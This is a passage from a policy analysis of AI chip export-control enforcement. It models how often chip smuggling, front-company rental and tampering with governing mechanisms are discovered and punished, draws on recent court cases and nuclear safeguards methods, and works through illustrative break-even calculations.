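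In public, the chip industry has questioned whether the signals are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account.

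The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group contains three bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration in mid-November, so it may well be in the group, but that depends on the final text.

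EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, already in use, checks whether chips are at authorised sites using data the servers send and the delay in their communications. The owner controls those servers, so the data are only as trustworthy as the attestation behind them, which the service supports only on Blackwell and newer chips. Nvidia's staff also inspect some customers' sites, which helps establish that the chips exist but would reveal tampering only if the staff looked for it.

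### What a lack of known cases means

Prosecutors in the cases described earlier did not allege that anyone had disabled a governing mechanism. The simplest explanation is that there has been little to disable, since operating licences for AI chips are still only designs and Fleet Intelligence only monitors. At present, the main reason to tamper with a chip's reporting would be to hide that the chip has moved, so tampering is more an aid to smuggling than a separate route.

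If chips with real limits come into use and no tampering cases become public after a few years, the lack of cases will be harder to interpret. Suppose m tampering operations have been running for an average of t years, and each is discovered at a rate of h per year. If discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody has found any of them is exp(-hmt). The figures in the table are invented.

| Tampering operations | Average years at risk | Discovery rate per year | Chance of no discoveries |
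|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 55% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2% |

Two years without a report of tampering would be strong evidence against ten fairly visible operations, but would hardly distinguish one fairly visible operation from ten almost invisible ones. An analyst who initially considered no tampering and ten almost invisible operations equally likely would still give the ten operations a 40% chance after those two years. The lack of reports limits only the product of h, m and t, so an analyst cannot use it to show that tampering is rare without independent evidence about h.

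A lack of public reports is even weaker evidence, because whoever discovers tampering may have reasons not to announce it. A manufacturer may quietly fix a flaw, and an intelligence agency may want to keep watching those responsible.

Defenders can get better evidence by testing their own inspections. A regulator could place a known number of altered chips among those being inspected and count how many the inspectors find, much as Puschner and colleagues did with their design files. This would estimate the sensitivity s for the alterations in the trial, though not for methods the regulator had not thought of.

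Until such trials exist, a reasonable working range for h at a site that nobody inspects is 0.01 to 0.1 per year. The upper end corresponds to five insiders who each have a 2% chance per year of reporting the scheme, and the lower end to a loyal team whose alterations pass every remote check. This range is a judgement based on less evidence than the ranges for smuggling and rental. Inspections add about nsf per year if the owner alters chips one at a time. If 1% of chips are altered, examining 30 chips with a sensitivity of 0.5 raises the range to 0.16 to 0.25. Examining 300 raises it to about 1.5 to 1.6, above the working ranges for both other routes. Physical inspections add almost nothing if the owner uses a shared software flaw that attestation misses, so the analyst has to estimate how soon someone else will find the flaw.

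## Estimating what follows discovery

What an attacker loses after discovery depends on whether investigators can identify it, which penalties can be enforced against it, and whether it keeps the computing power. These factors differ among participants in the same scheme, so a broker may go to prison while the company that ordered the chips keeps using them.

### Identifying who was responsible

In smuggling, the people who moved the chips are the easiest to identify because they handled the goods and the paperwork. In the Houston case, investigators seized a misclassified shipment of chip boards in Atlanta in February 2025, according to CyberScoop. An undercover agent also allegedly watched staff relabel Nvidia chips at a New Jersey warehouse managed by one defendant's company.

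Payments can lead investigators from an exporter to the firms funding it. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a case against two people behind ALX Solutions, a Californian company founded 20 days after the relevant licence requirement took effect. Firms in mainland China and Hong Kong allegedly paid for its chips, though its export papers listed other recipients.

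The end user is harder to reach. The Wire China reports that court papers in the Houston case identified the Chinese company that sought many of the chips. But Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what the Commerce Department can investigate inside China, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). The paper contrasts this with chips smuggled to Russia, which researchers could trace because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons containing them; nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over a server.

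Evidence against a state needs particular care. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that EarthMade's owner sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. Even if prosecutors prove this, the government may have bought smuggled servers without organising the smuggling.

For a rental, the provider's records quickly identify the company that signed the contract and the account that paid. Morrison Foerster advises providers to keep logs of who used their systems, when and from where. These logs may connect a front company to its real customer, unless the only people who log in work for a middleman.

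Tampering may be the hardest route to discover, but it can be the easiest to attribute, because an altered chip in its registered owner's data centre implicates that owner. The owner can still blame the seller, a repair firm or a previous owner, so evidence of tampering would be much stronger if the chip had been inspected at delivery. If someone compromised the chip during manufacture, the owner may be a victim, and investigators would need evidence from the factory.

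### How doubt weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model, prompted by cyberwarfare, of deterrence when the culprit is uncertain. Several potential attackers face one defender, who receives an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. The defender must weigh the signal against how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place.

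Suppose, with invented figures, that either firm A or firm B ordered a diverted shipment, and that the evidence points to the right firm 70% of the time. If both firms were equally likely to be guilty beforehand, evidence against B makes B 70% likely to be guilty. If A was three times as likely as B, the same evidence makes B only 44% likely to be guilty. A defender who wants 60% confidence would punish B only in the first case. In the model, an attacker that becomes more aggressive encourages the others in the same way, by drawing suspicion away from them.

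In the model, better evidence usually helps. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but seeking too much certainty can weaken it. For example, if the evidence points to a firm in 100 cases and the firm is guilty in 70, the defender with the 60% threshold punishes all 100. If a new forensic test divides them into 50 cases where guilt is 95% likely and 50 where it is 45% likely, the defender punishes only the first 50. This is much fairer, but the number of guilty firms it punishes drops from 70 to about 48.

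Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can also backfire. If a remote check flagged many altered chips with few clues to who altered them, a regulator might become less willing to act on any one flag.

The standard of proof depends on the sanction. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas US export regulations let officials blacklist a company on "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed while the Justice Department was still investigating it. An analyst should therefore use a higher probability of attribution when estimating the risk of lost supply than when estimating the risk of prison.

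### The maximum penalties

As enacted in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. Smuggling charges carry up to 10 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Officials can also bar the offender from exporting, and courts can order the forfeiture of goods and proceeds.

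The rule allowing fines of twice the value matters most for large orders. On the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s mentioned earlier, it allows a fine of $240 million, or $100,000 per chip. That amount per chip stays the same however large the order is, whereas a fixed fine or a prison sentence is spread over more chips as the order grows.

Fines are effective only against those who can pay them. In the Houston case, the Department of Justice says Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain, but Dennis reports that the local US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Established firms have more to lose. In July 2025 a leading US maker of chip-design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for exports to a blacklisted Chinese entity. Six months later a European company settled for $1.5 million over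 its Chinese subsidiary's transfer of chipmaking items. Morrison Foerster describes both settlements. Neither involved smuggled AI chips, so they are only a rough guide to what a chip buyer might pay.

Officials can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation. Grunewald and Fist report that officials are reluctant to impose them, and that China's long record of smuggling US technology has rarely led to penalties of any kind. The maximum penalty is therefore an upper limit on F, the monetary value of the formal penalty, but a poor estimate of it.

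### What has happened in court

The table lists the main cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | People charged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | 2 | Charged August 2025 |
| Houston | 3, and Hao Global | One person and the company pleaded guilty; two people pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 4 | Charged November 2025 |
| Super Micro | 3 | One pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty, one at large |
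| Thailand route | 3 | Charged March 2026 |
| EarthMade, California | 1 | Arrested October 2026 |
| Taiwan | 9 | Charged August 2026 |

Of the 16 people in the six US cases, at least two have pleaded guilty and at least one is a fugitive. EconoTimes, which counts 14 defendants in five US cases, also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't say which cases these were in. Some defendants may already have been sentenced, and at least one prosecution is weaker than the charges suggest.

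Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sentencing is set for September 2027, nearly four years after the alleged start of the scheme. The plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want it, so one conviction can raise the probability of attribution for everyone the defendant dealt with.

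The Houston case shows how politics can reduce the chance of punishment. On the day prosecutors announced it, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s, one of the models involved, to vetted customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that the White House's internal discussions of the policy might help prove their client's innocence. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to disclose such material and indicated that the case would be dismissed if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the judge soon withdrew the demand but again delayed the trial.

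Many investigations may never reach court. Dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Insiders told CBS that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others interfered, and that investigators turned to the FBI instead.

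If "dozens" means at least 24 stalled investigations, and the six US cases are the ones that went ahead, at most 20% led to charges. That is a very rough starting point for s, the probability of punishment after attribution. It could be too high, because charges do not always end in punishment. It could also be too low, because some stalled cases may have become FBI cases, and investigators may never have identified a culprit in others. It may also be out of date, since Congress has increased the export-control bureau's budget for 2026 by 23%.

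### Who bears the loss

Most of the people charged by US prosecutors had sold chips, bought them for resale or shipped them. The companies that wanted the computing power are mostly in China, where US agents cannot arrest anyone or collect a fine. These companies may still depend on foreign suppliers, so A, the loss from being identified, can be far larger for them than any formal penalty.

The next table applies the earlier formula, L = D + a × (A + s × F), to three participants in one smuggling scheme. All its figures are invented, and the dollar amounts are per chip.

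| | Broker | Buyer that needs foreign suppliers | Buyer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on discovery alone (D) | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Probability of attribution (a) | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Loss from being identified (A) | $800 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Probability of punishment after attribution (s) | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Formal penalty (F) | $4,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Sanction loss (L) | $2,740 | $6,300 | $300 |

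The two buyers face the same investigators and laws, but one has 21 times as much to lose. An analyst will learn little from refining the estimate of s without knowing whether the buyer depends on foreign suppliers.

When the attacker is the buyer, its L should not include the broker's prison sentence. The broker's risk affects the buyer through the price of the chips, which belongs in the up-front cost M, so adding the broker's sentence to L would count it twice.

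### Smuggled-chip prices and risk

The idea that illegal sellers charge for risk comes from research on drugs. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argue that dealers accept the danger of prison, seizure and violence only if the price compensates them, so enforcement works much like a tax. Because most of a drug's retail price is added after import, Reuter and Kleiman doubted that tougher action against importers would raise street prices much.

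Unlike drugs, chips are already expensive before anyone smuggles them, so a smuggler can face serious risk even when the percentage markup is small. As an invented example, suppose a broker moves 1,000 chips a year, priced at $50,000 each, has a 20% annual chance of punishment and would pay $10 million to avoid being punished. The broker needs an extra $2,000 per chip to compensate for the risk, which is only 4% of the chip's price. A broker who faces the same risk but moves 100 chips a year needs an extra $20,000 per chip, or 40%.

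Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. A 4% markup would be hard to notice among quotes for different servers and order sizes. The finding is better evidence that seizures were rare, because if customs took one chip in ten, sellers would have to charge about 11% more for the rest just to recover the cost of the hardware. It is also consistent with brokers underestimating their risks, since sellers charge for the risks they perceive.

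Scarcity can raise prices without a change in risk. In 2024 smuggled chips arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was not especially tight. To separate the effects of scarcity and risk, an analyst can compare quotes for the same server, in the same month, in China and in a country where it is legal. If prices rise in both places, the likely cause is a worldwide shortage. If the gap widens just after a series of arrests, while delivery times stay the same, sellers are probably charging more for risk. A seller's surcharge for guaranteed delivery is even more informative, because it roughly shows how likely the seller thinks it is that the goods will be lost.

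The 2024 prices predate all the cases in the table of court outcomes, so they cannot show what a broker charges for risk in 2026. The United States also now considers licences for some chip sales to China and imposes a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the US on their way to China. A Chinese company that can get a licence has little reason to pay a smuggler a markup much above 25% for the same chip, however great the smuggler's risk. The markup on chips with no legal supply, such as Blackwell models, is likely to be a better guide to the price of risk, although it will also reflect greater scarcity.

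### What would punish tampering

Export rules mostly govern where chips go and who uses them, so an owner who bought a chip lawfully and alters it without moving it might not violate them. Tampering carries a clear penalty only if a law, export licence or contract requires the governing mechanism to keep working.

Export licences are the most direct way to do this. The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China already places conditions on what happens after delivery, including who may use the chips remotely, as Morrison Foerster explains. A similar condition could forbid disabling the mechanism, and a breach would carry the ordinary export-control penalties. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exporters to report tampering they learned of, which would help with discovery but would not in itself punish the tamperer.

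The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include firmware. It is uncertain whether the ban covers a lock meant to limit computing.

Sales contracts and software licences can bind owners abroad. Software licences commonly forbid reverse engineering, and a chipmaker could respond to a breach by voiding the warranty, withholding updates and refusing further sales. A contract could also make the owner responsible for any altered chip in its possession unless the owner promptly reported the damage. The chipmaker would then not have to prove who altered the chip or who gave the order.

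The penalties are weaker if the owner's government tolerates the tampering. Local courts may not enforce the contract, police will not seize the chips, and the government may compensate a firm that loses its foreign suppliers. The owner can still lose assets abroad and future chip purchases. A firm that has no foreign assets and no future chip purchases to lose would lose almost nothing from sanctions, even if investigators can prove what it did.

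### Whether discovery ends use

| Route and circumstances | Does discovery usually end use? |
|---|---|
| Smuggling, chips still in transit | Yes, if officials seize them |
| Smuggling, chips delivered to a country that tolerates it | No, unless they need an operating licence that still works |
| Rental from a provider willing to act | Yes, once the provider closes the account |
| Rental from a provider that is part of the scheme | Not at once |
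| Tampering in a country that enforces the rules | Yes, if officials seize the chips or shut them down |
| Tampering in a country that tolerates it | Usually no |

*Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* (Wu, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Blackwell chips had turned up at a data centre in Shanghai, where US agents cannot seize them.

A rental contract should let the provider suspend or end service when it suspects a violation, as Morrison Foerster advises. Without such a clause, a provider that cuts off a tenant on incomplete evidence risks a contract dispute.

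Withholding an operating licence does not stop an attacker who has disabled the licence check. The regulator then has to reach the chip physically or through the owner's government.

Often the analyst will not know whether discovery would end use. If q is the probability that it would, the average time in use is

q × (1 - exp(-hT)) / h + (1 - q) × T

and the cost per chip-year is M + (1 - exp(-hT))L divided by that time. In the earlier example with a discovery rate of 0.25, the cost was $10,410 if discovery ended use and $6,580 if it did not. At even odds it is about $8,060.

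## Comparing the three routes in a worked example

Nuclear safeguards analysts have long compared the ways a state could secretly obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting it from a declared plant, misusing a civilian reactor, importing it or building a hidden facility. Inspectors cannot watch everything, so analysts rank these routes by difficulty, time, cost and probability of detection.

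### How nuclear analysts compare paths

The IAEA calls its method acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways to obtain weapons material, divide each into steps, and set the goal of detecting every step. One example in IAEA (2014) is a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and then secretly separate the plutonium. Inspectors would have four chances to notice. Analysts do not judge whether the state intends to do any of this.

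The method is in use today. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., 2026) describes IAEA software that helps analysts set a performance target for each step, such as a required probability of detection, and then shows how often and how thoroughly inspectors must check to meet that target.

The Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries developing new reactors, has a more detailed scheme. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) rates each path on six measures, most of which have a counterpart for chips.

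| Nuclear measure | Example of a scale | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Probability that the attempt fails | Share of chips that tampering ruins |
| Cost | Share of the military budget per year | Money cost per chip-year |
| Time | Months or years to finish | Delay before the computing is available |
| Material type | Usefulness in a weapon | Chip model, and how many can work together |
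| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards detect the path | Chance of discovery over the service life |
| Detection resource efficiency | Energy capacity covered per inspector-day | Chips covered per inspector-day |

Technical difficulty can add to the money cost. If chips cost $30,000 each and tampering ruins one in five, the attacker spends an average of $37,500 on chips for each one that works, and the extra $7,500 is part of the cost of tampering.

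To find the probability of detection for a whole path, analysts multiply the chances of escaping detection at each step and subtract the result from one. If the chances of detection at four independent steps were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, to use invented figures, the total would be about 70%. The forum also advises analysts to account for how long each step lasts. A smuggler who faces a discovery rate of 0.6 per year during six months of buying and shipping, then 0.2 per year during three and a half years of use, has the same total risk as one who faces 0.25 per year for four years.

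In this scheme, analysts model concealment as its own path rather than just widening the uncertainty to allow for it. A chip smuggler who buys dummy servers should therefore appear as a separate case, with a higher cost and a lower discovery rate.

The forum refuses to combine its six measures into one score, because analysts usually do not know how much a state wants to avoid detection. It recommends comparing paths measure by measure and discarding only those that are worse on every one. The formulas for chips do combine cost and detection, using the sanction loss L to represent the loss from being discovered. This is defensible only if the analyst treats L as specific to a particular attacker and tries several values. The IAEA is even more cautious, and its safeguards glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

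Some nuclear researchers have nevertheless put detection and attractiveness on one scale. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues grade each step of a path from 0 to 3 on difficulty, time and cost, average the three grades, and add up the averages. The path with the lowest total gets an attractiveness of 1, and a path with twice that total gets 0.5. The state's expected payoff is the attractiveness multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, minus the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the sanction is 1, the easiest path has a 30% chance of escaping detection, and a path half as attractive has an 80% chance. The payoffs are -0.4 and 0.2, so the state prefers the harder path.

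Their method needs detection probabilities for hidden facilities, which nobody has measured. Listner and colleagues consider four ways to estimate them:

- Borrowing the figure for declared facilities is simple but almost impossible to validate.
- Updating a prior probability as evidence arrives requires knowing how likely the state was to cheat in the first place.
- Counting past cases leaves very few data points.
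- Estimating the errors at each stage of the inspectors' own work still requires a number for every stage.

The discovery rates for chips, which rest on a few counted cases and on judgement, have the same weaknesses. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the IAEA may set targets for effort where detection probabilities are unavailable, such as how often analysts review information and inspectors visit. A chip regulator could likewise set the number of random inspections without claiming to know h.

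### The base case

Consider a buyer who wants ungoverned compute for four years and can choose any of the three routes. All the inputs are invented.

| | Smuggling | Rental | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money cost | $45,000 per chip | $17,520 per year | $30,000 for a lawful chip, plus X |
| Discovery rate per year (h) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sanction loss (L) | $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Does discovery end use? | No | Yes | Yes |

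The smuggled chip has no governing mechanism and sits in a country that tolerates it. Rental costs $2.00 per hour, around the clock. The aim is to find the break-even value of X, the cost of tampering with one chip.

Counting only money, smuggling is cheaper than rental, at $45,000 / 4 = $11,250 per chip-year compared with $17,520, so smuggling is the benchmark. Tampering costs ($30,000 + X) / 4 per chip-year, which equals the cost of smuggling when X is $15,000.

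Now add exposure. The chance that someone discovers the smuggled chip within four years is 1 - exp(-0.25 × 4), or 63.2%, so the expected sanction is 0.632 × $20,000 = $12,640. The buyer keeps using the chip either way, and the cost per chip-year is

($45,000 + $12,640) / 4 = $14,410

For rental, the expected sanction is simply added to the yearly price:

$17,520 + 0.5 × $5,000 = $20,020

Smuggling therefore remains the benchmark. For tampering, the chance of discovery is 1 - exp(-0.05 × 4), or 18.1%, and the expected sanction is 0.181 × $20,000, or about $3,625. Because discovery ends use, the average working life drops from 4 years to 0.1813 / 0.05 = 3.625 years. The cost per chip-year is

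($30,000 + X + $3,625) / 3.625

Setting this equal to $14,410 and multiplying both sides by 3.625 gives $33,625 + X = $52,240, so X is about $18,600. The hardening margin is about $3,600.

| | Smuggling | Rental | Tampering at X = $15,000 | Tampering at X = $18,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-year, money only | $11,250 | $17,520 | $11,250 | $12,150 |
| Chance of discovery in four years | 63% | 86% | 18% | 18% |
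| Cost per chip-year with exposure | $14,410 | $20,020 | $13,410 | $14,410 |

A designer who stopped at $15,000 would leave tampering about $1,000 per chip-year cheaper than smuggling.

The margin is small because large amounts nearly cancel. Smuggling's expected sanction raises the break-even by $12,640, while tampering's lowers it by $3,625. The tamperer also loses an average of 0.375 years of use, worth $14,410 a year, which lowers the break-even by another $5,400. In this example, tampering is much harder to discover than smuggling, but a tamperer who is discovered loses more.

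Rental costs more than smuggling and is more likely to be discovered, but its expected sanction is lower, at $2,500 per year against $3,160. An analyst following the forum's rule should therefore not discard it. Rental would become cheaper than smuggling only if the buyer weighed sanctions about 9.5 times as heavily as the example assumes.

The example leaves out electricity and other running costs, which a rental price normally includes. These costs do not affect the break-even when smuggling is the benchmark, because owners of smuggled and altered chips both pay them for every year of use.

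### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Price of a smuggled chip | Market quotes, which have changed enormously |
| Rental price | Good market data for lawful customers, but none for fronts |
| Price of a lawful chip | Rough assumption; actual prices vary by model and server |
| Discovery rate, smuggling | Cases and volume estimates, which support roughly 0.1 to 0.6 |
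| Discovery rate, rental | Judgement; 0.5 is the top of the working range |
| Discovery rate, tampering | Guess within a working range of 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Sanction losses | Guesses; they depend mostly on whether the buyer needs foreign suppliers |
| Whether discovery ends use | Inferred from who controls the chips |
| Four-year life | Convention; older chips still find buyers |

The best evidence is on prices. The example assumes that a smuggled chip costs 1.5 times the lawful price, which no longer matches the market for the newest chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports quotes of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price.

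This markup is recent. Six months before June 2026, dealers were quoting about 4 million yuan for a B300 server, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). That is roughly $570,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, close to the US price that Ferreira's figures imply. By June, prices had more than doubled. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, links the rise to enforcement and a customs freeze, and reports that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. A four-year service life may therefore be too short for a buyer with few alternatives.

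Rents have also risen above the example's figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53. At the $2.74 transaction price, renting one H100 continuously for a year costs about $24,000, compared with $17,520 in the example.

For B300s, smuggling costs more than renting, which reverses the order of the two routes. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a black-market price of $3 million per server and a US rent of $7.19 per hour. With eight chips per server and a four-year life, smuggling costs about $94,000 per chip-year, while renting costs about $63,000. These figures are rough because few sales may take place at $3 million, given that Shenzhen resellers say B300s are out of stock, and because a front company might pay more than the ordinary US rent.

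The same report shows that the routes affect one another. B300 rents inside China rose by almost 10% after the US restricted remote access in November, while US rents fell by about 7% from October. Buyers who lost access abroad, or could not find servers to buy, and turned to chips already in China are a more likely cause than a worldwide shortage, which would have raised rents in both countries. An analyst who assumes a higher price for one route should therefore consider how prices on the others would change.

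### Carrying ranges through the calculation

A simple way to handle uncertain inputs is to change them one at a time and recalculate the break-even tampering cost. The ranges below are illustrative, and the discovery rates come from the working ranges.

| Input changed | Range | Break-even at the low end | Break-even at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a smuggled chip | $30,000 to $150,000 | $5,000 | $39,000 |
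| Discovery rate, smuggling | 0.1 to 0.6 | $13,100 | $23,600 |
| Discovery rate, tampering | 0.01 to 0.1 | $25,700 | $10,900 |
| Sanction loss for both smuggling and tampering | $0 to $50,000 | $10,800 | $30,400 |
| Service life | 3 to 6 years | $18,800 | $17,100 |
| Discovery rate, rental | 0.05 to 0.5 | $18,600 | $18,600 |

The price of a smuggled chip matters most. Above about $67,400, rental becomes the cheapest alternative, so further increases in that price leave the break-even at $39,000. The discovery rate for rental has no effect in the base case because smuggling is cheaper than rental at every rate in the range. An analyst with limited time should check smuggling prices before refining that rate.

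Some of these results are below the $15,000 break-even calculated from money alone, so the hardening margin could be positive or negative. Counting exposure lowers the break-even if the sanction loss for smuggling and tampering is less than about $10,800 per chip.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs move together. The table changes both sanction losses at once because the same buyer would suffer either loss. The discovery rates may also be linked. If the rate for smuggling is at the low end of its range and the rate for tampering is at the high end, the break-even is $5,900, and in the opposite case it is $31,200. But if better enforcement raises both rates together, the break-even falls only from $19,800 with both low to $15,500 with both high. Knowing whether the two rates share a cause can therefore be more useful than narrowing either range.

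A simulation like the one Epoch AI ran to estimate the volume of smuggling can vary all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a range and specifies which inputs tend to rise together. For each draw, the program records the cheapest alternative to tampering and the resulting break-even.

The program has to choose the cheapest alternative separately in each draw. Suppose a smuggled chip is equally likely to cost $30,000 or $150,000. Using the average price of $90,000 makes rental the benchmark and gives a break-even of $39,000. But calculating the break-even at each price gives $5,000 and $39,000, which average $22,000.

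The Generation IV International Forum asks analysts to report best estimates with their uncertainty. For chips, the most useful results would be the spread of break-even costs and how often each route was the cheapest. However, even ten thousand simulation draws would not make the results more reliable than guessed inputs such as an invented sanction loss.

### Common errors

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. In the base case, including the tamperer's $30,000 chip in both the up-front cost and the sanction loss lowers the break-even from $18,600 to about $13,200 and makes the existing chip look safer than it is. For smuggling, the $45,000 price already reflects the broker's risk of punishment, so adding the broker's expected punishment, say $5,000 per chip, to the buyer's sanction loss counts it twice and raises the break-even to about $21,500. To avoid both errors, an analyst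 can list everything the attacker would lose and enter each item once.

Another error is to use the discovery rate for one site when a single discovery would expose the whole network. Suppose an owner keeps altered chips at two sites, each with a discovery rate of 0.05, and investigators who found one would soon search the other. Every chip then has a discovery rate of about 0.1, and the break-even drops to $10,900. A calculation may contain this error if its rate stays the same however many sites or shipments the operation adds.

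Tampering can look far too expensive if the analyst divides its fixed costs among too few chips. Suppose developing a method costs $5 million and applying it costs almost nothing. The cost per chip is then $50,000 for an owner with 100 chips, well above the break-even, but $500 for an owner with 10,000. Tampering becomes cheaper than smuggling at about 270 chips. If the developer can sell the method to other owners, their chips count too, so an analyst should repeat the comparison for the largest group that could plausibly share the cost.

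The three labels make it easy to miss routes that combine methods. The base case assumes that smugglers can still obtain chips with no governing mechanism. Once those chips run out, a smuggled chip also needs tampering, so smuggling is no longer a separate alternative. For a buyer who can lawfully obtain a governed chip, rental becomes the benchmark and the break-even rises to about $39,000. Running costs now affect the break-even, and at $2,000 per year they would lower it by about $7,250.

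A buyer whom the law bars from owning the chip has to smuggle it before tampering with it. The two money costs add up, and so do the discovery rates if the risks are independent, giving 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. If the buyer can keep using the chip after discovery, the chance of discovery over four years is 69.9% and the expected sanction is about $13,980. Against rental at $20,020, the break-even is

4 × $20,020 - $45,000 - $13,980 = $21,100

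This is again before running costs. The same chip therefore needs different amounts of hardening against different buyers.

Renting smuggled chips inside China is also a mixed route. The tenant signs a rental contract, but the supplier faces the risks of smuggling and presumably charges for them. An analyst would probably overstate the tenant's risk by using the discovery rate for a front company that rents from a cautious foreign provider.

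## Deciding whether hidden tampering needs more hardening

In the base case, counting exposure raised the break-even tampering cost from $15,000 to about $18,600 per chip. That $3,600 margin depends on how often someone discovers tampering, what the attacker then loses, and whether the attacker can keep using the chip. Other plausible assumptions make the margin more than three times as large, or negative.

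### How the break-even changes

In the table, smuggling and rental are the same as in the base case, except that the last two rows remove the sanction loss from every route.

| Case | Discovery rate for tampering | Does discovery end use? | Break-even tampering cost (X) | Hardening margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable tampering | 0 | – | $27,600 | $12,600 |
| Owner keeps the chip after discovery | 0.05 | No | $24,000 | $9,000 |
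| Base case | 0.05 | Yes | $18,600 | $3,600 |
| More visible tampering | 0.19 | Yes | About $0 | -$15,000 |
| No sanction loss, owner keeps the chip | 0.05 | No | $15,000 | $0 |
| No sanction loss, owner loses the chip | 0.05 | Yes | $10,800 | -$4,200 |

An attacker who tampers undetectably avoids smuggling's expected sanction of about $12,600, and this saving accounts for the whole margin in the first row. Secrecy can therefore add no more than smuggling's expected sanction to the break-even. Even if investigators caught every smuggler, the margin could not exceed the full sanction loss, which is $20,000 here.

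The expected sanction for tampering and the working life lost if discovery ends the chip's use reduce this to $3,600 in the base case. The margin disappears at a discovery rate of about 0.07 per year. At 0.19 per year, the altered chip lasts only 2.8 years on average, and tampering costs as much as smuggling even if the alteration is free.

An attacker that has no sanction to fear and would keep the chip even if discovered gains nothing from secrecy, so its break-even is the $15,000 from money costs alone. If discovery would end its use of the chip, secrecy has some value because it prolongs that use, but the break-even still cannot rise above $15,000. Concealment therefore creates a positive margin only against attackers who fear exposure.

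This result assumes that smuggled chips stay in use after they are discovered. If officials could seize them, even an attacker with no sanctions to fear would pay to avoid smuggling. Its cheapest alternative would be rental at $17,520 per year, and undetectable tampering would break even at about $40,000 before running costs. An analyst should check whether officials can seize smuggled chips before concluding that a defiant attacker puts no value on secrecy.

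### What hidden use costs the defender

These figures describe the attacker's choice and leave out the harm to the defender, which may be greater when tampering stays hidden.

Altered chips tend to stay hidden longer than smuggled ones. In the base case, a smuggled chip runs for four years but stays hidden for about 2.5 of them on average, while an altered chip runs for about 3.6 years and stays hidden throughout. In models of inspection, the inspector's loss often grows with the delay before detection, and Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* assumes that it grows in proportion to that delay.

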